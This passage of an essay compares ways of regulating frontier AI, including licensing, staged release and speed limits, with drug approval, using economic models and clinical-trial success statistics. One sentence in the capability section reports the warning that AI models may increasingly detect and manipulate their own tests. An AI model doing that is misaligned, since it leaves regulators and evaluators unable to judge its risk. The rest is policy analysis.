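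Anthropic's framework is milder than the comparison with aircraft suggests. An airliner needs a certificate before it carries passengers, and a drug needs FDA approval before it goes on sale. The framework offers lawmakers several options, but the basic one mainly lets an agency respond after a developer has released a model, so a model would usually reach the public unless somebody had found a problem. The agency could act if the developer or evaluator had not done the required work properly, or if the assessments had found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards in use. It could then seek fines, a ban on further releases or, in extreme cases, limits on access to models already in use.

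Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, favours a system closer to the FDA's, in which companies would have to show that a model is safe before releasing it. An advantage is that not knowing whether a model is safe would count against releasing it. But nobody has an equivalent of a phase 3 drug trial for catastrophic risk.

A regulator would need about 3 million test conversations without a failure to be 95% confident that a model gives catastrophic help in fewer than one in a million conversations. If the failure rate were one in a million, the chance of seeing no failures in that many conversations would be (1 − 0.000001)^3,000,000, or about 5%. Automated testing makes this feasible, but the result would apply only to conversations like those tested, and a determined attacker would look for different ones. The regulator would probably also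 need evidence about what the model cannot do at all and how quickly the company can detect misuse.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, has promoted regulating AI systems in tiers based on how autonomous, general and intelligent they are. A system weak in all three would face no special requirements. One strong in two would need approval of its safety case before deployment, and one strong in all three would need official approval before training as well. Systems above a fixed amount of computing power would be banned until countries agreed to raise the cap. That cap would be about as easy to apply as a nuclear threshold, although it would become outdated as training methods improved. Autonomy and generality are much harder to measure, so there could be a lot of disagreement about which systems belong in the middle tiers.

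In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for developers to improve their models more slowly so that risk prevention could keep up. His November essay proposed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a "speed limit" on using AI to improve AI, and government involvement in pacing the frontier. He rejected a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he feared that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

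Under the speed limit, a developer would have to wait before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Parekh reports that Amodei wants a legal wait of 60 to 90 days and that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself. Like a quarantine, the wait applies even if nobody has correctly judged how dangerous the model is, whereas a capability threshold depends on that judgment. The wait helps only if the company or an evaluator uses the time to look for problems.

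Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a "chilly reception" for the proposals outside Anthropic. Some critics think they are too weak. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that states should remain free to pass stricter laws and that compliance should not protect a company from lawsuits. But he considers even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate", and objects that a company trying to lead on safety by building the most advanced models also speeds up the race.

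### The case against licensing

Opponents' first objection to licensing is that it could lead to regulatory capture, in which an industry controls the rules meant to restrain it. Large companies can afford evaluators and lawyers that a small rival may not. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's support for regulation has drawn this accusation. The spending and revenue thresholds in Anthropic's framework largely answer the complaint about cost, because they exempt small developers, but they don't determine who would write the standards. Much of the relevant expertise is inside the leading companies, so an agency might come to define safety as whatever those companies already do.

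Regulatory capture could especially disadvantage developers of open-weight models. A company that hosts its model can offer classifiers and monitoring as evidence of safety, but a developer that publishes weights cannot ensure that users keep its safeguards. A standard written around hosted models might therefore exclude open ones even if their benefits outweighed their risks.

Another objection is that politicians could use licences to reward friends and punish critics. Government influence over trusted partners already creates some of this risk, and so did the directive that took Fable 5 offline in June. Anthropic's framework suggests protections under which the agency would have to treat equally capable models alike, might be allowed to act only on listed violations, and might have to persuade a court before imposing a penalty.

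These protections cause delays. The FDA took two and a half years to remove Makena after proposing its withdrawal, which is probably longer than most models stay at the frontier. Anthropic suggests that in an emergency a temporary order could take effect at once and lapse unless a court upheld it. This seems a sensible compromise, though even a short order can be expensive if it is wrong.

A licensing law would also face legal challenges in the United States. American courts have sometimes treated computer code as speech, so a developer forbidden to publish weights could claim that the ban violates the First Amendment. Since 2024, courts have stopped deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear laws, so a vague phrase such as "significant risk of catastrophic harm" would invite lawsuits. Lawmakers could define the risk more precisely, but the definition might soon be out of date.

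Amodei accepts that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions, and he writes that rules drafted in 2023 or 2024 might have imposed pointless paperwork while missing the main dangers. He thinks the risks are now clear enough to justify binding rules. Even so, the objections are much stronger against a licence that officials can grant or refuse at their discretion than against duties to test models, publish the results and admit outside evaluators.

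### Capability and risk

Participants at a 2025 meeting at Oxford examined what the tiers should measure, a question that licensing alone would not settle. They concluded that capability tests alone are a weak basis, since the danger also depends on who can use a model, what safeguards it has and how much harm could follow. They proposed basing the tiers on risk, which combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity, and using capability as one part of the evidence.

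Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, so a tier based only on capability would treat them alike, despite their different safeguards and users. Capability tests can also be wrong. Testers may miss an ability that a user later discovers, and Anthropic warns that models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests.

Risk is closer to what regulators care about, but it is much harder to estimate. Suppose one expert puts the yearly chance of a disaster that kills a million people at 1 in 10,000, and another puts it at 1 in a million. The expected number of deaths is 100 a year by the first estimate and one by the second. There is no record of such disasters to check the estimates against, so a developer that wants a lower tier could easily find an estimate that supports it.

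A regulator can get some of the benefits of both approaches by using something measurable to decide which models need scrutiny, and a risk assessment to decide what safeguards they need. European law already works roughly like this, with computing power as the first step. The quality of the result then depends largely on who does the assessment and who has to prove the case. The existing regimes differ widely on both:

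| Regime | Property graded | Decision-maker | Burden of proof | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratories | Danger of the organism and the work | Usually the institution, with official consent for the riskiest work in Europe | The user assesses the risk; in Europe, doubt means stricter safeguards | Loss of funding or permission, and legal penalties where the rules are binding |
| Drugs | Benefits, risks and strength of the evidence | Drug regulator | The company must show that the drug works and that its benefits outweigh its risks | Halted trials, refusal, fines or withdrawal |
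| Nuclear material | Type, enrichment and quantity | Nuclear regulator, using fixed thresholds | The holder must measure the material and show that it can protect it | Fines or loss of the licence |
| AI models | Capability in company policies; in law, mainly computing power or capability | Usually the developer; the European Commission for the EU class | The developer judges its own model; above the EU line, it must show why the model is an exception | Mostly reputation under company policies; in the EU, fines, restriction or recall |

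## What mathematical models of staged approval predict

Economists have modeled when a regulator does better by approving a product in stages than by allowing or banning it outright. The basic reasoning uses only arithmetic.

### A worked example

Suppose a product is worth 10 to society if it is safe and costs 40 if it is harmful, and there is a 25% chance that it is harmful. Releasing it to everyone is worth, on average,

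(0.75 × 10) − (0.25 × 40) = 7.5 − 10 = −2.5.

A ban is worth 0, so a regulator who can only approve or ban the product should ban it, even though it is probably safe.

Now suppose the regulator can release the product to 10% of users first. If the product is harmful, this stage has an 80% chance of revealing the harm before the product reaches everyone else, in which case the loss is 4 instead of 40.

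| Outcome | Chance | Value | Chance × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, and eventually reaches everyone | 0.75 | 10 | 7.5 |
| Harmful, and the first stage reveals it | 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 | −4 | −0.8 |
| Harmful, and the first stage misses it | 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05 | −40 | −2.0 |
| Total | 1 | | 4.7 |

Staged release is therefore worth 4.7. This figure leaves out false alarms and the benefit lost while most users wait for a safe product, but staged release would still be better than a ban even if delay destroyed 60% of a safe product's benefit.

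The table is also based on the assumption that 10% of the users means 10% of the harm. If the harm spreads to everyone from the first stage, discovering it then comes too late to limit it. The loss in the second row is then 40 instead of 4, and the total is 7.5 − 8 − 2 = −2.5, the same as for full release.

More generally, if the first stage has a chance *d* of revealing harm and lets through a share *c* of the total harm, staging improves on full release by

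0.25 × 40 × *d* × (1 − *c*).

Since *d* and (1 − *c*) are multiplied, good monitoring can't make up for a complete lack of containment. With *d* at 80%, staging beats a ban only if *c* is below about 69%. For a tablet, *c* is probably close to the share of patients who take it. For a gene drive, or an AI model whose weights leak from the first few users, it could be close to 100%. Shrinking the first stage usually reduces *c*, but tends to reduce *d* too, because rare harms are less likely to show up in a small group of users.

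### Manski's partial approval

Manski's proposal for drugs goes further, because the share of patients who get the drug changes as evidence arrives. Suppose the existing treatment gives an average benefit *α*, and the new drug's average benefit lies somewhere between *L* and *U*. If a share *δ* of patients gets the new drug and it turns out as badly as possible, the loss is (*α* − *L*)*δ*. If it turns out as well as possible, the loss from withholding it from the others is (*U* − *α*)(1 − *δ*). Manski makes the larger of these losses as small as possible by setting them equal, which gives

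*δ* = (*U* − *α*) / (*U* − *L*).

Manski illustrates this with a life-threatening disease. Patients on the existing treatment live for an average of 3.5 of the next five years. Nothing is known about the new drug at first, so its average could be anywhere from 0 to 5, and the formula gives it to (5 − 3.5)/5 = 30% of patients. Each year's deaths then narrow the range:

| Years since the drug appeared | Possible average survival on the new drug (years) | Share of new patients who get it |
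|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 5 | 30% |
| 1 | 0.90 to 4.50 | 28% |
| 2 | 1.78 to 4.42 | 35% |
| 3 | 2.64 to 4.36 | 50% |
| 4 | 3.48 to 4.32 | 98% |
| 5 | 4.30 | 100% |

The share falls slightly after the first year, although only 10% of patients on the new drug died, compared with 20% on the old one. This is because the formula is based only on which outcomes are still possible, and gives no weight to the likelihood that a drug with a good first year will also have a good second one.

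A regulator who cared only about the average result would usually give the drug to everyone or to no one outside a trial. If the new drug's average were equally likely to be anything from 0 to 5 years, its expected result would be 2.5 years, which is worse than the existing treatment's 3.5. Learning about the drug doesn't require treating 30% of patients either, since a much smaller share of a large population would supply the data. The main reason for wide partial use is therefore to limit the worst mistake.

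Manski also assumes that patients respond alike from one year to the next, and that regulators see outcomes as they occur and can randomly assign the whole patient population. The last assumption is unrealistic in the United States, so the practical version relies on capped, temporary sales licences. Phase 3 trials would last long enough to measure what patients care about, such as survival, and would end in an ordinary yes-or-no decision. Manski conjectures that companies would accept longer trials because they could sell some of the drug during them.

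One objection is that similar patients would get different treatment. Manski replies that everyone would have the same chance of getting the drug, as in a military draft lottery. That answer suits random assignment better than a sales cap, under which the drug might go to patients with the best insurance or the most persistent doctors.

The cap on sales is for the period when the regulator doesn't know whether a drug is good or harmful. The blog Healthcare Economist objects that it is hard to justify limiting a good drug or selling a harmful one at all, which would be convincing if the regulator could tell them apart. Its practical objections are stronger. Longer trials cost more, and insurers might not pay for a drug before full approval, in which case early sales would do little to cover that cost. Manski also leaves open how the scheme would affect the invention of new drugs.

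### How strict the test should be

A regulator can vary the evidence it demands as well as the number of people who get the product. The usual standard allows a 2.5% chance of passing a useless drug, whatever the disease. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated what that chance should be for 25 of the deadliest diseases in the United States.

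Their method weighs the harm of approving a useless drug with side effects against the harm of rejecting one that works. In an earlier version of the paper, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) took both harms from national data on death and disability. They put the harm from side effects at 0.07 per patient, on a scale where death is 1. They set the harm of rejecting a working drug equal to the severity of the disease, which is 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer. They also counted harm to patients during the trial and harm from delaying a good drug, and they assumed before the trial that each drug had a 50% chance of working.

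The optimal chance of approving a useless drug was 27.9% for pancreatic cancer, 16.6% for cirrhosis of the liver, 1.3% for diabetes and 1.2% for prostate cancer. The usual 2.5% threshold was too strict for 20 of the diseases and too lenient for five. The 2019 version gives ranges of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

The lenient 28% standard follows from weighing a drug's likely benefit against its likely harm. With these values, approval is worthwhile if the chance that the drug works, multiplied by the severity of the disease, exceeds the chance that it doesn't, multiplied by 0.07. A 9% chance that the drug works is enough for pancreatic cancer, while prostate cancer requires about 58%.

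The direction of this result is more convincing than the exact figures. If only 10% of pancreatic cancer drugs entering the trial worked, the best standard for a trial of the same size would fall from 28% to roughly 9%. In its draft guidance on such methods, the FDA treats this starting probability as information from before the trial rather than as a personal belief. *Considering some anti Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026) defends that approach. Good prior information would help, but it may not exist for a new type of drug.

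The calculation also assumes that a rejected drug would have removed the whole burden of the disease, but many useful cancer drugs add only a few months of life. If a drug removed a tenth of the burden of pancreatic cancer, the two errors would do about the same harm per patient, and the case for such a lenient test would be much weaker. Analysts can refine some of these inputs for a particular product. Chaudhuri, Adamson and colleagues (2023) applied the method to heart-failure devices in *Patient-Centered Clinical Trial Design for Heart Failure Devices via Bayesian Decision Analysis*.

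### Slow adoption of a risky technology

Most of the harm from a drug falls on patients, whereas Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, consider a technology such as AI that could spread through the whole economy and might turn out to be disastrous. Each industry can keep its old technology or switch to the new one, which improves faster. If a disaster happens, some of the industries that have switched can't switch back.

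In the main example, there is a 20% chance that the technology is disastrous. If it is, the disaster arrives after 20 years on average, half of the industries using the technology cannot stop using it, and the yearly damage is one to five times what they produce with it. Each year without a disaster lowers that chance slightly, and after 20 such years it has fallen from 20% to about 8%.

The best policy is to let the least dangerous industries adopt the technology first, and the others as confidence grows. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%. The faster technology takes longer because its power to do damage also grows faster, and because most of its benefits lie far in the future, so a delay now loses a smaller part of them. This holds only if the potential damage is large, and if it is small, faster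 improvement is a reason for wider adoption.

These numbers depend heavily on the discount rate, which is how much less a benefit counts for each year people have to wait for it. Acemoglu and Lensman use 4%, just above the faster growth rate of 3.8%. At 4% the faster technology takes longer, but at 5% their formula gives about 32 years for it and 36 for the slower one. Because the results are this sensitive to the discount rate, reading the paper as advice to wait 60 years for AI would be a mistake.

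Acemoglu and Lensman also examine a regulatory sandbox, which lets firms try out a new product within limits. In their version, the less dangerous industries may adopt the technology freely and the others must wait until a set date. The sandbox can therefore control the order in which industries adopt, which a uniform tax can't. A tax delays everyone but lets firms adopt in the order that suits them, and an industry that could do great damage to society might adopt early because it would suffer little of that damage itself. The sandbox works only if the regulator has some idea which industries are dangerous.

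In the model, unlike in the worked example, evidence arrives at the same speed however few industries use the technology, so people learn simply by waiting. The case for some early use is stronger if people can discover a danger only by using the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge this and leave it for later research. They add that faster adoption could be best if regulation could prevent misuse.

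### Why a fixed cap can work

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that everyone sees the same evidence. In practice, a developer often knows more about its product than the regulator does and may not share what it knows.

Suppose the developer of the product in the worked example gains the full 10 if it is safe, but bears only 10 of the 40 in damage if it is harmful. The developer expects to gain from release if the chance of harm is below 50%, while society expects to gain only if it is below 20%. If private tests put the chance at 35%, the developer will release the product even though the expected damage to society exceeds the expected benefit. Asking the developer for its estimate doesn't help much, since it has a reason to give a low one.

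Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, call this situation "weak optimism". They find that when the regulator doesn't know what the developer will learn, or when, the rule with the best guaranteed result is a fixed entry fee plus a hard cap on either the developer's research or the extent of use.

Below the cap, the developer pays nothing extra to continue, so its decision depends only on what it learns. Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that the developer always wants to go at least as far as the regulator does, so if bad news persuades the developer to stop, the regulator would want to stop too. At the cap, the developer has to stop whatever it believes, which protects the public from a developer that would continue on weak optimism.

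Without a cap, the possible loss in some of the examples is unlimited. The worst case is a technology that causes no trouble for a long time. The developer takes each quiet period as a good sign and becomes just confident enough to continue, until something goes badly wrong. A tax that rises steadily with development doesn't solve this.

The cap also stops a developer with strong private evidence that its product is safe. Koh and Sanguanmoo accept this drawback because the regulator can't tell that developer from one that is only weakly optimistic. The regulator may raise the cap only when its own evidence improves, which is a good argument for giving regulators their own testers. This dependence on the regulator's evidence also limits what follows from the years without accidents in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, since a lack of accidents should reassure a regulator only if it would have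 heard about any that happened.

### When the developer runs the tests

A drug company pays for its own trials and can abandon them. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) shows that a regulator can therefore make itself worse off by demanding a lot of evidence. The regulator asks for more because the company is paying, and the company, seeing that approval is unlikely, gives up, sometimes on a drug that works. If the regulator can commit to a standard in advance, it should choose a more lenient one than it would otherwise insist on, which makes both sides better off.

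Henry and Ottaviani also ask when society is better off letting the company decide when to stop testing and seek approval. If research is free and delay does no harm, the company stops too early and too many harmful drugs get through, so a regulator that sets a standard in advance is better. If research is expensive enough or delay harmful enough, company control can be better, because it discourages fewer companies from testing and gets good drugs to patients sooner. They liken company control to the American system of the early twentieth century, and a standard set in advance to the system after 1962, when the thalidomide disaster led Congress to strengthen the FDA. Their analysis compares models, so it isn't evidence that the earlier system served patients better.

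In McClellan's *Experimentation and Approval Mechanisms* (2022), the regulator can change the approval standard during testing. The standard starts at a fixed level. If the results become so poor that the company is about to quit, the regulator lowers the standard just enough to keep the company testing. The regulator doesn't raise it again if results improve, and lets the company quit if the evidence becomes bad enough.

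Suppose finishing a trial would cost a company $20 million and approval would be worth $200 million. The company continues only if its chance of approval is at least 10%. If poor early results cut that chance to 8%, a slightly lower approval standard might bring it back to 10%, and the regulator would get evidence it would otherwise lose. But approvals that follow long testing are then more likely to be mistakes.

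The best rule can also include a fast track when the company has private information about its product. A confident company can choose a low initial standard, but if its results fall too far, the standard jumps above the ordinary one. This discourages companies with weak products from choosing the fast track, because they are more likely to face the stricter standard.

This leniency differs from Koh and Sanguanmoo's hard cap because the regulators in the two models have different information. McClellan assumes that test results are public, for example because the company has to register its trials in advance, so the regulator sees bad results and can decide how lenient to be. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, the regulator has only what the developer tells it, so it needs a limit that doesn't depend on the developer's claims.

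McClellan also assumes a company that stops testing gets nothing. This is roughly true of a drug company, but an American AI developer can skip a test and release its model anyway, so a lower standard would do little to encourage testing. A legal duty to test would probably do more.

### What the models leave out

The regulators in these models usually follow the best rule once they know it, but deadlines and habits also influence real regulators. Cohen, Gurun and Li found that drugs approved shortly before informal deadlines were associated with significantly more hospitalisations, life-threatening incidents and deaths, which is consistent with officials rushing to finish pending reviews. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2014) argue that behavioural biases also distort the FDA's decisions.

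Lobbying can have a similar effect. Suppose pressure from the developer leads the regulator in the worked example to ignore half of the first-stage warnings. The chance of stopping a harmful product then falls from 80% to 40%, and the value of staging falls from 4.7 to 1.1. A rival's lobbying can also persuade the regulator to keep a safe product in a narrow tier.

The models also mostly assume that products are put in the right tier. Under self-classification, a developer might put a harmful product in a tier that allows full release at once. If this happened with three in ten harmful products, staging would be worth about 2.5. Staging would still be better than a ban until nearly two thirds of harmful products avoided it this way, so a staged system can still be worthwhile despite a fair amount of cheating if its other parts work well.

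A more basic problem is that a product can change after clearance. Manski assumes that a drug works the same way every year, and McClellan gives each product a fixed quality that testing gradually reveals. These assumptions are reasonable for a tablet, but an AI developer can retrain a model or connect it to new tools, and evidence about the old version may then be of little use in judging the new one. If a product that was safe at clearance had a 10% chance of later becoming harmful to everyone, and nobody checked it again, staging in the worked example would be worth only 0.95.

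*Regulation with Experimentation*, by Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, comes closer to this problem by letting learning continue after release and allowing the product to be withdrawn if enough bad news arrives. Withdrawal limits the damage from a bad update, but only after some people have used it. The regulator could instead require a new first stage for every important update, which would be slow for a product that changes every few weeks. Somebody would also have to decide which updates are important, and if the developer decides, the problem of self-classification returns.

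## What the counts of drug approvals show

Any model of staged approval needs a starting guess about how many products are good. Montazerhodjat and Lo, for example, assumed that half of the drugs entering a main trial are effective. Drug companies and regulators have kept records for decades, so researchers can compare such guesses with actual outcomes.

### How many drugs pass each phase

The best-known industry figures are in BIO's *New Clinical Development Success Rates 2011-2020 Report*, from an American biotechnology trade association and two partners. The figures cover 9,704 development programmes at 1,779 companies, according to Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies*. A programme is one drug tested against one disease, and it passes a phase if the company takes it on to the next. For every 1,000 programmes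 that enter phase 1, the figures imply:

| Stage | Share that pass | Programmes left | Programmes stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 52.0% | 520 | 480 |
| Phase 2 | 28.9% | 150 | 370 |
| Phase 3 | 57.8% | 87 | 63 |
| FDA review | 90.6% | 79 | 8 |

The overall success rate is 0.520 × 0.289 × 0.578 × 0.906 = 0.079, or 7.9%.

Phase 1 stops the most drugs, but phase 2 is the hardest to pass, since seven in ten of the drugs that reach it go no further. Phase 2 is usually the first real test of whether a drug helps patients, so animal results and a good safety record in volunteers are evidently poor predictors of that. Passing phase 2 isn't a reliable guide either, since only 79 of the 150 drugs that pass it are approved. If regulators allowed general sale of every drug that passed phase 2, nearly half of those drugs would be ones that are never approved under the present rules.

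In the table, the FDA stops only 8 programmes, while companies stop 913. Companies know roughly what evidence the agency will demand, and they rarely pay for a large trial that they expect to fail. The FDA's standard therefore has most of its effect through companies' own decisions.

The drugs that companies drop aren't always bad. Epistemic AI (2026), a software company, analysed phase 2 and phase 3 trials that ended early and found that business decisions were a leading reason. For example, a drug that works about as well as three existing rivals may never reach the FDA.

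*Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024) gives the newest count from the same database, covering 2014 to 2023. The four rates were 47.3%, 28.0%, 55.0% and 91.8%, which multiply to 6.7%. Success fell most in phase 1, from over 75% in 2006–08 to under 40% in 2021–23. Chancellor says this is because companies now often enrol patients in phase 1 and look for early signs that the drug works, so they abandon weak drugs sooner. That is probably an improvement, but it should have raised phase 3 success, which also fell.

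Roland (2026) reports in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* that success rates in 2025 were much the same as the year before. Small companies that used AI to develop drugs did better than similar companies in phase 1, with 75% of programmes passing, but no better in phase 2. Most had used AI to design molecules, usually for known biological targets. The sample was small, and too few of these drugs had finished phase 3 to compare.

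### Why the counts disagree

*Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* (Wong, Siah and Lo, 2018) reports a much higher overall success rate of 13.8%, using records from 2000 to 2015 on more than 21,000 compounds. Most of the difference comes from how the paper treats missing records.

Suppose a database shows 100 drugs in phase 2, of which 30 went on to phase 3, and another 20 drugs in phase 3 that have no phase 2 record. The usual method leaves out those 20 and gives a phase 2 success rate of 30%. Wong and colleagues assume that they passed phase 2, which gives 50 out of 120, or 42%. A missing phase 2 record can only be noticed if the drug reached a later phase, so leaving these drugs out removes only successes. When Wong and colleagues applied the usual method to their own data, the overall success rate fell from 13.8% to 6.9%.

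Their method is better if the trials happened and nobody recorded them. It is too generous if companies skipped phase 2, although the researchers argue that companies do this mainly when phase 1 results are compelling.

The phase success rates also can't be multiplied to get the overall success rate. They are 66.4% for phase 1, 58.3% for phase 2 and 59.0% for phase 3 including FDA review, and their product is about 23%. A programme still in phase 2 counts as a success for phase 1, but the overall rate excludes it because its outcome isn't known yet.

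Counting drugs instead of programmes also changes the success rate. If a company tests one drug against three diseases and wins approval for one, that is one success in three by programme and one in one by drug. Schuhmacher and colleagues counted only each drug's first approval at 18 large companies from 2006 to 2022. The success rate averaged 14.3% and ranged from 8% at AbbVie to 23% at Amgen. AbbVie still had the best-selling drug of the period, Humira, so a low success rate is not necessarily bad for business.

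A drug entering phase 1 therefore has roughly a 7% to 14% chance of approval, but the chance varies widely between diseases. Wong and colleagues found an overall rate of 3.4% for cancer programmes and 33.4% for vaccines against infectious diseases.

These figures allow a rough check on the assumption that half of the drugs entering a main trial work. If a single trial detects a working drug 90% of the time and passes a useless one 2.5% of the time, a phase 3 pass rate of 57.8% implies that about 63% of the drugs work and that fewer than 2% of those that pass are useless. For cancer, where Wong and colleagues found that 35.5% of phase 3 programmes reached approval, the same calculation implies that 38% of the drugs work and that about 4% of those that pass are useless. This supports Prasad and Makary's case for relying on one main trial. But the calculation covers only errors due to chance,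 and a trial that measures the wrong thing can pass many more drugs that don't help.

### What became of accelerated approvals

The FDA knowingly takes that risk when it grants accelerated approval based on a surrogate measure. Tibau, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, traced all 166 cancer indications that the FDA approved this way from 1992 to 2022. An indication is a particular use of a drug, so one drug can have several. By August 2024, the FDA had converted 102 of them (61%) to regular approval, 30 (18%) had been withdrawn, and 34 (20%) still had accelerated approval. The median time was 3.1 years to conversion and 3.8 years to withdrawal.

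*Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021* found that, across all diseases, the FDA had converted half of its accelerated approvals to regular approval by the end of 2021, and 12% had been withdrawn. Many of the rest were recent. Outside cancer, *US Food and Drug Administration Accelerated Approval Program for Nononcology Drug Indications* found that three quarters of 57 indications had qualified for conversion. Only one had been withdrawn for lack of evidence that the drug worked, and that took more than eleven years. No drug in this group was withdrawn for safety reasons, but the FDA often added its most serious type of warning after approval.

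Some companies are late with their confirmatory trials. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* covers American cancer drug approvals based on trials without a comparison group. By August 2025, 67 of these approvals were still unconfirmed, and 18 of those were past their deadline.

The FDA sometimes converts a cancer drug's accelerated approval to regular approval even though the drug has not been shown to lengthen or improve life. Ian Liu and colleagues at Harvard examined 46 cancer indications that received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017, so that each had at least five years of follow-up. Hayes (2024) reported in *Study* that the FDA converted 29 of them. The drugs improved both survival and quality of life in seven of the 29, only survival in another seven and only quality of life in six. They had shown neither benefit in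 the other nine. So 63% of the 46 indications received regular approval, but only 43% had a demonstrated benefit in survival or quality of life. AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024) reports that, in a larger set of conversions that the same researchers studied, one followed a confirmatory trial with negative results.

The FDA has also become more willing to convert accelerated approval to regular approval on the evidence that a drug shrinks tumours. None of the 28 conversions from 2013 to 2020 relied on this measure, but seven of the 19 from 2021 to mid-2023 did. Many of these drugs had received accelerated approval because they shrank tumours. If the same kind of evidence is enough for regular approval, the provisional stage does little to resolve the original doubt.

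The newer figures are no more encouraging. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) covers 90 cancer indications that received accelerated approval from 2012 to 2020. By November 2024, trials had shown longer survival for 27 and no survival benefit for 30, and the effect on survival was unknown for the other 33. A survival benefit is hard to show, especially in slow-growing cancers, where patients often go on to other treatments that make the comparison less clear. Edward Cliff, one of Liu's co-authors, recommends collecting good data on quality of life in such cases.

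### Patients who could not wait

The main defence of accelerated approval is that a patient with advanced cancer may die before the confirmatory trial ends, so a drug approved three years later on better evidence would come too late. Accelerated approval gave some patients early access to pembrolizumab, an immune therapy that is now a standard treatment for melanoma and lung cancer.

Naci and colleagues tried to measure this benefit among people on Medicare, the American public insurance scheme for those aged 65 and over. They estimated that about 179,000 people got a cancer drug early and gained about 76,000 years of life in total, an average of five months each. Three approvals, all for melanoma or lung cancer, accounted for 68% of the gain. Nearly half of the indications brought no gain, and four appear to have shortened lives. About 30,000 people received a drug for an indication that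 was later withdrawn.

Because the results are so uneven, the share of drugs that fail is a poor measure of the programme. A stricter standard that kept out every failure would still have done harm if it had also delayed those three successes. The FDA couldn't know in advance which drugs those would be.

However, early access cost Medicare an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 per year of life gained. American analysts often treat $100,000 to $150,000 as good value. The cost per year of life gained was about $26,000 for melanoma and $4.5 million for breast cancer. The average would have been about $179,000 if early access had lasted no more than 17 months, the median length of a confirmatory trial. Much of the waste therefore came from slow confirmation, which regulators can address.

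Tibau and colleagues found that drugs converted to regular approval in a median of 2.8 years if the confirmatory trial was already running at accelerated approval and 5.6 years if it wasn't. This is consistent with Congress's decision in 2022 to let the FDA require an early start, although companies may also start trials sooner when they are confident in a drug. Drugs that lengthened survival converted in 2.2 years, compared with 3.7 for the others, so patients have some reason to be wary of a drug that has long gone unconfirmed.

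*Real-World Clinical Oncology Outcomes Associated with the Accelerated Approval Pathway* (To, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result, with patients on most of the drugs studied doing better in ordinary care than patients on existing treatments. The team included staff of Genentech, which makes cancer drugs. Doctors chose each patient's treatment, so differences between the patients could explain some of the result.

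### Japan's time-limited approvals

Japan's scheme for cell and gene therapies has produced too few cases for percentages to be meaningful. By November 2024, four products had received time-limited approval and none had received full approval, according to *Japan's Conditional/Time-Limited Early Approval System in Regenerative Medicine* (Hakariya, Ozaki and colleagues, 2025). Two had left the market because follow-up studies failed to show that they worked. The other two, for spinal cord injury and brain cancer, were still on temporary approval.

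One of the failures was HeartSheet, the muscle-cell patch for heart failure. In its original trial, the heart's pumping got worse in two of the seven patients and improved in none. Japan gave the manufacturer, Terumo, five years to compare 60 treated patients with 120 untreated ones. *Review Mechanisms for Advanced Medical Therapies in Japan and Thailand* reports that Terumo had recruited fewer than ten halfway through. It later got three more years. The data it submitted, on 49 treated and 102 untreated patients, did not show that the patch delayed deaths from heart disease or improved pumping. Terumo stopped sales in July 2024, the day after the health ministry's decision. Each treatment had cost about $99,000, split between national insurance and the patient.

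Collategene, a gene therapy for blocked arteries in the limbs, went on sale with stronger evidence. In a randomised trial, ulcers improved in all 11 treated patients who had them, compared with two of five on placebo. The later study still did not confirm the benefit.

Hakariya and colleagues think the ministry judged HeartSheet fairly in the end but question whether it should ever have been on sale. The expiry date did little to speed up that judgement, because Japan extended it when recruitment fell behind. HeartSheet was available for almost nine years, longer than most of the American cancer approvals that were withdrawn.

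### The first device of a new kind

Approval times also give some idea of the disadvantage of being first. The economist Ariel Stern compared high-risk medical devices in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) and found that the first device of a new kind spent 7.2 months (34%) longer in the approval process than the devices that followed it, or roughly 28 months compared with 21. Stern estimated that the delay added at least 7% to the cost of bringing a device to market.

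The wait had little to do with how novel the technology was. This suggests that much of the delay came from uncertainty about what evidence to ask for. The first application helps to settle that question for later applicants, so a company may prefer to let a rival go first. The delay is not inevitable, since earlier studies of drugs found the opposite pattern, in which early entrants had an advantage. But a new licensing system for AI models would start without any precedents.

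### Harm avoided and drugs never tried

Success rates can't measure how much harm the trial phases prevent. If a company abandons a drug because it damages the livers of two volunteers, nobody learns how many patients it would have injured on general sale. The 480 programmes that stop in phase 1 might include another thalidomide or only harmless, ineffective drugs, and the success rate would be the same in either case.

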